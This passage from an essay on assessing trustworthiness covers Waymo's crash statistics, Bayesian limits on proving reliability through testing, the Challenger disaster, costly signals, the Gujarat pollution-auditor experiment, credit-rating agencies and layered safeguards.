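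Deaths are harder to assess. Federal reports contain no fatal crash involving a Waymo, or any other car of its kind, from July 2021 to the end of 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). By early October 2026 there had been three (Los Angeles Times, *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, 2026). One person died in San Francisco in a collision between an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles, and a motorcyclist died after hitting a Waymo in Arizona. In both cases a human driver had run into the Waymo from behind (Westword, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, 2026). In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of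 the three. The count may since have risen, because a crash involving two Waymos in Phoenix on 16 November left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, 2026).

Two of the three deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles. The rule of three applies only when there have been no failures, but the same reasoning gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 6.3/n after two failures and 7.8/n after three. For comparison, 1.20 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2024, according to *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo.

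| Waymo to June 2026 | Crashes with serious injury or death | Deaths, whoever was at fault | Deaths, if Waymo is charged with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected at the human rate | 58 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Observed | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Observed rate per 100 million miles | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 95 per cent upper bound on that rate | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 21 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

For serious injuries, even the upper bound is about a seventh of the human rate. Luck cannot plausibly explain 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. But human drivers would have killed only about three people over the same distance, and a fleet exactly as deadly would have two or fewer deaths about 37 per cent of the time, so two deaths are unremarkable. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately.

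The last column can't be compared directly with the human rate of 1.2, even though its upper bound of 1.1 is just below it. The column leaves out deaths for which Waymo was not to blame, while the human rate includes every death on the road. A fair comparison would also excuse human drivers who were hit by somebody else. Counting every death in a crash that involved a Waymo makes Waymo look worse than it should, because the national rate counts each death once even if three cars were involved. The rate at which a typical car is involved in a death is therefore somewhat higher than 1.2. The main problem remains after either correction, because two or three events are too few to measure a rate. With three deaths, Waymo's cars would have to reach a total of about 650 million miles without another before the upper bound fell to 1.2.

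Serious injuries have fallen by 95 per cent, but there is reason not to assume the same of deaths. If deaths had fallen as much, Waymo should have been involved in about 0.16 of them by June 2026, with only about a 1 per cent chance of two or more. This calculation is weak evidence by itself, because the national death rate is a rough guide to city streets. Waymo also offers evidence from simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes in the role of the driver who had started them, and 82 per cent in the role of the other driver. These simulations are useful, but they cover the ways in which human drivers kill people, and a machine may kill people in other ways.

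### Who the cars are compared with

The comparison with human drivers depends on which human drivers Waymo chose. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman objects that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, an objection he and Widen also make to such comparisons in general. He called Waymo's claim to be saving lives already "hype". Waymo was then giving 50,000 paid rides a week, and he calculated that at that pace it would need about 20 years without a death to match the average driver. Waymo's mileage has since grown much faster than that pace implied, from about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024 to 271 million eighteen months later, but his objection to the average still stands.

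Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, drunk drivers included. Researchers assessed earlier inventions such as automatic emergency braking in the same way. Waymo adds that nobody records how many miles sober people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the average car and 90 per cent fewer than cars built between 2018 and 2021. So the age of the cars explains very little of the difference, at least for injuries. No comparable study accounts for drunk driving, and Waymo concedes that it cannot yet adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

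The average driver is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a careful driver with a new car cannot learn from the published figures whether taking a robotaxi home would be safer than driving.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Its researchers read the federal reports of crashes between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes of driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower, close to the 82 per cent Waymo now claims. The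 judgements were subjective, though at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each crash, and the mileage still came from Waymo.

The results also varied between cities. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, it was 4 per cent higher. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90 per cent reduction, but it covers a longer period, counts only crashes with injuries, and gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where Waymo drives most. Scanlon and colleagues cite a study which found that, after Waymo opened its service to the public in San Francisco, human drivers crashed over 30 per cent more often in the places Waymo's cars went than in the county as a whole. If the Institute's human rate needed to be raised by 30 per cent, its 35 per cent reduction would become 50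 per cent. The evidence that these cars crash less often than people is good, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on how the comparison is made.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

The standard for airliners, at most one catastrophic failure of a given type per billion flight hours, is much stricter than any Waymo has tried to meet. By the rule of three, showing through testing that a design meets it would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

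In 1993 the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this argument in Bayesian terms. Strigini (2025) summarises it in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, saying that the flying an aircraft can do before certification adds almost nothing to whatever confidence people already had in a one-in-a-billion claim. Littlewood and Strigini also argued that the other kinds of evidence offered for such claims were too weak to support them.

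A clean run implies little about the future. Suppose a person has no idea how reliable a system is and treats every chance of success from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n successes in a row, the probability that the next n trials will all succeed is (n + 1) / (2n + 1), which is just over one half. So after a thousand hours without a failure, this person would give roughly even odds of another thousand, and very poor odds of another billion.

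In the same exchange, the software researcher Derek Jones called RAND's 400-year calculation "silly" and questioned its assumption of only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day could cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a car is safe enough before allowing large numbers of them on the road. Strigini compared this to certifying an aircraft. Most types of large airliner have turned out to be very safe, but the regulator has to decide whether a new type will be one of them or one of the rare types that kill many passengers before engineers find the fault.

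However, engineers start out knowing how they designed the system, what their simulations showed and which backups they fitted. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020), which Strigini co-wrote, combines this knowledge with road testing by a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, engineers are 90 per cent confident before road testing that their car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. They might base this on a backup system that can always stop the car safely and is simple enough to check thoroughly. But they cannot say how dangerous the car would be if they were wrong. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would require them to guess, and a hopeful guess could make the car look safer than the evidence warrants. Zhao and colleagues instead use the least favourable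 assumption that fits what the engineers do know. If the car drives without a death, that means assigning the remaining 10 per cent probability to the car being only just more dangerous than a human driver, because road testing would take longest to expose such a car.

Raising a credence from 90 to 95 per cent means raising the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, the testing must therefore produce a likelihood ratio of 19/9, or about 2.1. Over n miles without a death, the likelihood ratio is e^((b − a)n), where a is the engineers' target death rate per mile and b is the human rate. If b is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a is a hundredth of that, the ratio reaches 2.1 after 69 million miles.

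| Confidence before testing | Likelihood ratio needed for 95 per cent | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 2.1 | 69 million |
| 50 per cent | 19 | 273 million |
| 10 per cent | 171 | 476 million |

Zhao and colleagues give the first and last rows, and the middle row follows from the same formula. The middle row's figure is almost identical to RAND's 275 million, so by this method RAND's figure suits someone who starts out undecided but is too lenient for a sceptic.

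The method is also strict after a death. If one person dies, engineers who started 90 per cent confident that their car was at least 100 times safer than a human driver would need 3.9 billion miles to be 95 per cent sure that the death rate is below 0.41 per 100 million miles. Someone who started with no opinion would need only 1.15 billion. The engineers need more because the method makes the least favourable assumption compatible with their claim, which is that if they were right, the car is almost incapable of killing anyone. A death is then overwhelming evidence that they were wrong.

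This approach lets the perfectionist's opponent use evidence besides the mileage, but the initial confidence still has to be justified. Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out how to justify strong enough prior beliefs about safety at the level people want from self-driving cars. If the 90 per cent reflects only a developer's optimism, the 69 million miles do not prove that the cars are safe enough.

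### What a single failure can show

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that managers had estimated a much lower chance of disaster than working engineers had.

An optimistic estimate of the shuttle's loss rate might be 1 in 100,000 flights, and a pessimistic one 1 in 100. If the loss rate is p, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵. This is 0.025 per cent on the optimistic estimate and 22 per cent on the pessimistic one, which makes the loss nearly 900 times as probable on the pessimistic estimate. Someone who had been 99 per cent sure of the optimistic estimate, with the remaining 1 per cent on the pessimistic one, should have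 been only about 10 per cent sure of the optimistic estimate after the loss.

The 24 successful flights before the accident gave NASA almost no evidence about which estimate was right. Such a run had a 79 per cent chance under the pessimistic estimate and a nearly 100 per cent chance under the confident one, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. By the rule of three, 24 clean flights rule out only loss rates above about 12 per cent. NASA could have flown safely for years without gaining any real evidence that the odds of a loss were as low as 1 in 100,000.

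It is reasonable, not perfectionist, to reject NASA's confident estimate after one loss in 25 shuttle flights, because the estimate implied that a loss was almost impossible. The water company's failure in one inspection out of four counts for much less, and the newcomer forgave it, because careful companies sometimes fail inspections. An engineer who had put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100 would have had little reason to change that estimate, however terrible the accident. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

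So one failure can discredit a person's stated odds without showing that the technology is useless. People might still choose to fly at a 1 in 100 risk if the mission is important enough, but they would need to know the risk. They should also be more doubtful about the same managers' other estimates, since whatever caused this error could easily have affected the rest.

### Counting kept promises

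Institutions also have records of keeping their word. Suppose a water company has made ten public promises and kept seven. Someone who began with no opinion, treating every level of reliability as equally likely, would put the chance that it keeps the next one at

(7 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 8/12, or about 67 per cent

The general formula for k promises kept out of n, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is (k + 1) / (n + 2). It works as if the person had seen one promise kept and one broken before they started counting, so with no record it gives one half. Ten promises are not many, so on the same assumptions the company's true reliability could quite easily be anywhere from 39 to 89 per cent.

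The formula treats all ten promises as equally informative, which they rarely are. Suppose the company kept seven promises that cost it almost nothing, such as publishing a newsletter and repainting the office, and broke three expensive promises to replace old pipes. If its next promise is to close a contaminated well and lose the income, the relevant estimate uses only the three expensive promises and is (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20 per cent.

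Likelihood ratios show why promises that are easy to keep are weak evidence of honesty. An honest company and a cynical one would both publish the newsletter, since neither would gain by breaking its word. If each does so 95 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a hundred newsletters leave the odds unchanged. But if an honest company replaces the pipes 90 per cent of the time and a cynical one 20 per cent, replacing them has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of honesty, and failing to do so has a ratio of 1/8. Anyone judging a water company or an AI developer by the promises it has kept should first ask which ones it had a reason to break.

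This also means that an institution can improve its score by making more easy promises. If the company adds twenty newsletters to its list and publishes them all, it will have kept 27 promises out of 30, and the formula will give 28/32, or 88 per cent, even though the pipes are as old as before.

### How a record can mislead

All of these calculations assume that the next trial will resemble the earlier ones. Every software update breaks this assumption. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because dividing them would leave too few for each. This is reasonable, but it means much of its record comes from software it no longer uses. Most updates probably make the cars safer, but a bad one could undo years of improvement. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a model that projects the past trend forward would not reflect the change until the next failure. Expanding to new places also breaks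 the assumption. Waymo's comparison covers city streets in places with little snow and excludes motorways, so it offers only indirect evidence about winter driving in Denver, where the company plans to open its service by the end of 2026.

Who reports the record also matters. American companies have to report crashes of driverless cars to the federal government but not how far the cars drive, and when the Institute did its study, only Waymo had published enough to calculate a crash rate. If companies with low crash rates publish them and companies with high rates don't, readers will overestimate the industry's safety. Closures can also skew the record. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in a later crash a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Both programmes later shut down, so anyone who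 judges driverless cars by the company still running the largest service leaves out two programmes that had serious crashes.

Fleet growth and changes in what companies must report can distort even an honest record. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, mainly because it had many more cars on the road. Its reported crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, but some of that fall may come from new reporting rules and not from better driving. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report even trivial contact. The threshold then moved closer to the one for human drivers. This is one reason to rely on serious injuries, which a rule change is less likely to exclude.

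Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes crashes in which its car made no contact, because police records do not count untouched human-driven cars either. This keeps the comparison fair, but it leaves out a kind of harm that an overcautious machine may cause more often than a person does. In October 2025, for example, a Waymo that was not cleared for motorways took a wrong turn onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a lane. Just over two minutes later, a car trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) describes the crash and mentions no contact with the Waymo. Its review of 78 serious crashes found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and that the Waymos' own mistakes were mostly of excessive caution.

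Near misses are easy to record as successes. On several shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets' joints, but the shuttle returned safely. Managers could count those flights as evidence that the seals could survive some damage. But engineers had not designed the seals to be damaged at all, so each flight was also a sign that they did not understand the joint. Before a failed seal destroyed Challenger, someone counting damaged seals instead of lost shuttles would have had several warnings in 24 flights, while the official record had none. Counting near misses can make a short record more useful because they happen more often than disasters and can reveal a trend sooner.

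A record is least informative when most of the harm comes from rare, very large events. Suppose an insurer collects £1 million a year in earthquake premiums, and once a century, on average, an earthquake costs it £200 million. The insurer loses £1 million a year on average, yet it has an 82 per cent chance of making a profit 20 years in a row. An investor who looked only at those years could not tell it from a sound business. A fleet of cars running the same software could have a similar problem, because one faulty update might cause hundreds of crashes on the same day. The rule of three assumes that each mile is a separate trial, which is false if a single mistake can affect all the cars at once.

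## Weighing motives and incentives

Suppose an investment fund buys the water company that has gone 25 years without contaminating the supply. The pipes and most of the staff stay the same, but the new owners have borrowed heavily and plan to sell in three years. The clean record comes from managers who expected to still be there when any neglected pipes failed. To judge the next three years, the newcomer also needs to know what the new owners would gain or lose by neglecting the pipes.

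Motives matter most when there is little other evidence. Suppose two residents look into the fund's finances, and one puts the chance that the company is still careful at 50 per cent and the other at 90 per cent. If the company then passes one surprise inspection, the likelihood ratio of 3 used earlier raises their estimates to 75 and 96 per cent. After five passes both estimates are above 99 per cent, so the residents' opinions about the owners hardly matter, provided that nothing about the company has changed in the meantime.

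Motives also help people predict what a company will do in conditions it has never faced. One company might replace its filters on time because an inspector comes every month, and another because its directors drink the water. Their maintenance records could be identical until the government cuts the inspector's budget. In the small, close societies Hardin (2004) describes, people punish free-riders, so moral commitment and self-interest both lead their neighbours to cooperate. An outsider would have trouble telling which motive mattered more until the punishments stopped.

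### Encapsulated interest

In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), Hardin uses the term "encapsulated interest" for cases where B's interests come to include A's. B wants the relationship with A to continue, so B has a selfish reason to take A's interests seriously in the matter at hand.

That reason is stronger the longer B expects the relationship to last. Suppose the water company could save £300,000 by not replacing its filters, its customers bring in £100,000 of profit a year, and skipping the filters carries a 50 per cent chance of losing all of them immediately. Owners who plan to stay for ten years would be risking £1 million, an expected loss of £500,000, so they should buy the filters. Owners who will sell in three years have an expected loss of only £150,000, so they do better by skipping the filters, unless a buyer would notice the old ones and pay less.

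Encapsulated interest is different from mere power over someone. *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a book Hardin edited, repeats his example of a person holding a gun to someone's head. The gunman knows his victim has an overwhelming interest in obeying, but he isn't trusting the victim.

The standard counterexample to Hardin's account, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a sexist employer who treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He values the relationship and serves most of their interests to preserve it, so he seems trustworthy on Hardin's account. The women would disagree if they knew why he employed them. The encyclopedia concludes that Hardin has described reliability rather than trustworthiness.

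Hardin's definition does mention "the relevant matter", so he could answer that the women can trust this employer to pay them on time but not to respect them. That helps, but the employer can still ignore the women's interest in not being objectified because they don't know he objectifies them. The same problem arises with institutions. A company that wants to keep its customers has a strong reason to look after the interests they can monitor and a much weaker reason to look after the rest. For example, a water company has a stronger reason to fix brown water, which customers will complain about, than to remove lead, which they cannot taste.

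### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular area. Benevolence is how far the truster believes the other party wants to do them good. Integrity means sticking to principles the truster finds acceptable. Benevolence and integrity are two different reasons for being willing to do what one is trusted to do.

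Integrity can justify trust in cases that encapsulated interest misses. If a water company's chemists would report lead because they think hiding it is wrong, they would do so even if customers couldn't taste it. But integrity justifies trust only if customers accept the principles involved. A manager who always puts shareholders first has principles, but customers may still be right not to drink the water.

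Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, tested the model in a 14-month study of employees' trust in their top managers. Employees' trust rose when the organisation introduced an appraisal system they found more acceptable, and their views of the managers' ability, benevolence and integrity accounted for the link. This is evidence about how people come to trust, but it does not show that the managers had become more trustworthy or that the employees had judged them correctly.

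Benevolence is the hardest of the three to rely on in an institution. A kind chief executive may leave next year, and a customer is unlikely to know what the current one feels. Outsiders usually have to infer willingness from what the institution does and what it stands to lose.

### Cheap pledges and costly signals

Untrustworthy parties make this inference difficult. O'Neill points out in the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* that they have to hide their untrustworthiness, because a false claim that everyone can detect achieves nothing. They will therefore copy whatever trustworthy parties do, as long as it is easy to copy.

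Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of trustworthy firms and 90 per cent of untrustworthy ones would sign a public pledge to put safety first. By Bayes' rule, someone who was 50 per cent sure that a firm was trustworthy should be only 51 per cent sure after it signs. If 60 per cent of trustworthy firms but only 10 per cent of untrustworthy ones would let outsiders publish every test result, someone who was 50 per cent sure of a firm should be 86 per cent sure after it does so.

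| What the firm does | Trustworthy firms | Untrustworthy firms | Likelihood ratio | New credence, from 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the pledge | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Refuses to sign | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Lets outsiders publish every result | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |
| Does not let them | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 31% |

A signature, like the water company's newsletters, gives very little reason for trust, but refusing to sign is almost as strong a reason for distrust as refusing to release the test results.

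Publishing the results is a costly signal, an act that is much easier for a trustworthy party than for an untrustworthy one. Expense alone isn't enough. A £1 million advertising campaign doesn't help anyone tell a careful water company from a careless one, because both can pay for it just as easily.

A promise of compensation could help customers tell a careful company from a careless one. Suppose a company offers to pay its customers £2 million if it contaminates their water. The careful company described earlier has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a year, and the careless one has a 20 per cent chance. The offer therefore costs the careful company £20,000 a year on average and the careless one £400,000. If it attracts customers worth £100,000 a year, only the careful company gains by making it.

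This works only if the company would have to pay. A company that expects to go bankrupt after a disaster can promise any sum, so customers would do better to ask that a bank hold the money. The offer also reflects what the company believes about itself, so a careless company that thinks it is careful will make the same offer.

Costly signals can lose their value once people know about them. If opening the test results wins enough customers, more untrustworthy firms will find a way to do it, perhaps by running the embarrassing tests in private first. If 40 per cent of untrustworthy firms managed this, the likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 1.5, and a credence of 50 per cent would rise only to 60 per cent.

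### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A customer who does not want to take a company's word can rely on an auditor, but then the auditor's motives matter. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

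In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran on 473 of these plants with the state's pollution regulator. They left about half of the plants under the old system and randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others, paying the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

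Near the end of the experiment, they also sent engineers to plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect checks. Auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of readings for soot and other particles were over the legal limit. The engineers found that 59 per cent were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with about a fifth of the engineers' readings.

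Across all the pollutants, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent under the new system:

| Share of readings | Plant chooses and pays | Random assignment, central payment and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The figures also show that a clean report became much stronger evidence of a clean reading. If auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, a reading they reported as within the limit had a 66 per cent chance of actually being within it under the old system, and a 92 per cent chance under the new one. The likelihood ratio of a clean report rose from about 1.5 to about 7.

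Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was less likely to report compliance at plants it was assigned than at plants that hired it. So the new system did not succeed just by attracting more honest auditors. The difference is less certain when the comparison uses only readings that the engineers repeated, because there were far fewer of those readings.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28 per cent reduction covering both air and water pollution, but Duflo and colleagues found a clear fall only in water pollution. A few very dirty plants under the old system also affect the result. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings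 nearly halves the estimate, although the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because most of the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator's behaviour probably explains this. It took its harshest measures, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports gave plants a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them.

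Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. They argue that the changes depended on each other, because without checks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and still reported falsely, and if plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have brought in work. They also warn that the engineers might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

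In 2015, Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, so neither the auditors nor the regulator has a say in who audits whom. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in the rules on authority and transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

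### The credit-rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to rate their risk of default. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies had an interest in maintaining a relationship, as Hardin's theory requires, but mainly with the banks that paid them rather than the investors who relied on their ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which the agency Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

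The downgrades do not prove that the agencies were biased, since an honest agency could also have failed to foresee a national fall in house prices. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies with better evidence. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. Neither study was a randomised experiment, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, but it suggests the same problem.

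The rating agencies are also a reason not to rely on reputation alone. A few large firms dominated the market, and each had a valuable reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues say that concentrated markets should give auditors a stronger incentive to do good work, but that recent American history suggests this is not enough without oversight. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required payment upfront, which made their fees less dependent on favourable ratings but still let the bank choose the agency. Who chose the assessor therefore matters as well as who paid, whether the assessment is of a mortgage security or an AI system.

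### Competence and constraint

Better incentives would not necessarily have helped the agencies predict house prices. Someone with good motives can still lack competence, like the father in Baier's story who fails to catch his son, and evidence about one is often no evidence about the other. Suppose the newcomer is 90 per cent sure that the water company is competent and 90 per cent sure that it is willing to do the job properly. If these are independent, the chance that it is both is 81 per cent. Even proof that its motives were perfect would raise this only to 90 per cent. To be more confident than that, the newcomer would need evidence of skill, such as inspections and staff qualifications.

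A self-interested party can still be very reliable if failure would bring serious enough legal penalties, liability or loss of future business. In Gujarat, the threat of losing their certification had done little to deter auditors from lying under the old system because hardly anyone checked their readings. Lying became riskier once engineers began checking, without any need to make the auditors more virtuous.

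It is less clear which penalty the auditors feared most. Even in the second year, the least accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees less per audit than the most accurate, while skipping the work could save them about 26,000. The difference in pay alone would not have made honesty worthwhile for an auditor who had been inventing readings. Many probably also worried about losing future assignments or their certification.

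This kind of constraint can disappear, for instance if the government limits a company's liability or the company can no longer pay damages. Integrity is less affected by such changes but is usually harder to verify.

### When audits distort the work

The engineers in Gujarat measured how much the plants were polluting, which was what the regulator wanted to know, but many audits measure something easier to count. In her 2002 lectures, O'Neill warned that officials often choose performance indicators because they are convenient, and that professionals then have to pursue the indicators even when this harms their real work. If one exam board sets easier papers, a school can rise in the league table by switching to it, even if the course is worse. A hospital can shorten its waiting list by concentrating on certain procedures, even if other patients need treatment more urgently.

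In the 2009 lecture, O'Neill argued that audit has two purposes, encouraging good performance and helping outsiders decide whom to trust, and that it can fail at either. Her example of the second failure is a medical consent form so long and technical that the patient signs without understanding it. The signature protects the doctor from liability, but a short, honest explanation would have given the patient a better basis for trust.

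O'Neill also observes that reported public trust fell over the decades when governments were expanding these systems, and she suspects the systems were the wrong remedy. The decline is weak evidence that audits reduce trust, since many other things changed over the same period and she herself argues that polls are a poor guide to whom people really trust. Her examples of perverse incentives are more persuasive because they show how an audit can do harm, although she does not measure how often audits do so.

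She recommends "intelligent accountability" rather than the abolition of audit. Institutions would have some freedom to govern themselves in ways that suit their work, within a framework of financial and other reporting neither fully standardised nor endlessly detailed. They would explain their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence. At a school, experienced teachers might sit in on lessons and read pupils' work as well as count exam passes.

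The Gujarat reform is consistent with this advice, since the auditors earned more for being accurate, whatever level of pollution they reported. But plants knew in advance when the auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls just for the visit. Expert judgement is harder to game this way, but also harder to check. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading a week or two later and expect a similar number, whereas two good inspectors may honestly disagree about the same school.

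## Valuing a safeguard that sometimes fails

Even under Gujarat's reformed audits, about 5 per cent of pollution readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. A perfectionist might say that a manager whose plant exceeds the limit will make sure its readings are among the false ones. This is an example of the worthlessness objection, which holds that a safeguard that can fail will fail when it matters, and will make people careless in the meantime.

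The strongest form of the objection is that average success rates are misleading. A lock may stop 99 of every 100 people who try a door, but most of them were never going to steal anything, and the one who gets in is the burglar. Because the owner trusted the lock, the burglar finds jewellery on the table that would otherwise be in a bank, and the owner is worse off than with no lock. Some of the objection's appeal may come from how much people resent being harmed by something that should have protected them, but the argument does not depend on that.

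Whether a safeguard tends to fail at the worst moment depends on what it has to stop. Bad luck, a persistent intruder and a firm deciding whether to break the law are different threats.

### Layers against bad luck

Imperfect safeguards can be combined to give strong protection against accidental hazards, such as storms and worn-out pumps, which are not aimed at weak points. Suppose a waterworks filters its water, adds chlorine, and has a monitor that shuts off the supply when it detects contamination, and that each layer stops 90 per cent of contaminated batches. If the layers fail independently, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of contaminated batches get past all three, even though no single layer would satisfy a perfectionist.

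This calculation is weak because it assumes the layers fail independently. A power cut could stop the filter, the chlorine pump and the monitor together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason. If a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause, then out of 10,000 contaminated batches, each layer misses 1,000, of which 100 get past all three layers for the shared reason. Only about 7 more get through because the layers happen to fail separately on the same batch. In total, about 107 batches, or 1.1 per cent, reach the taps.

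| Number of layers | Gets through if all failures are independent | Gets through if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

With shared failures, three layers let through more than ten times as much as the simple calculation gives, though still only about a ninth as much as one layer. If every failure were shared, three layers would protect no better than one. Adding a fourth layer hardly helps, but halving the shared failures would cut the total to about 0.6 per cent, so the waterworks should buy a separate power supply for the monitor before it buys another filter.

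The psychologist James Reason pictured layers of defence as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, which open, close and move as conditions change, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. Some holes come from mistakes by people on the spot, and others from what Reason called latent conditions, such as understaffing or poor equipment, which may exist for years before they contribute to an accident. A latent condition can make a hole in the same place in several slices, so the holes line up far more often than they would by chance.

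In May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into a well in Walkerton, a small town in Ontario. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. The town's utility was supposed to chlorinate the water, check the chlorine level every day and send samples to a laboratory. All three safeguards depended on the same few employees, who often added too little chlorine, recorded false chlorine readings and mislabelled samples.

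Physical layout can have the same effect. The tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa in 1989. The aircraft had three separate hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces, but pipes from all three ran through the tail, and debris from the engine cut them all. The crew steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, where 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The manufacturer later fitted a valve to one of the three systems, rather than adding a fourth, so that similar damage would not drain all its fluid.

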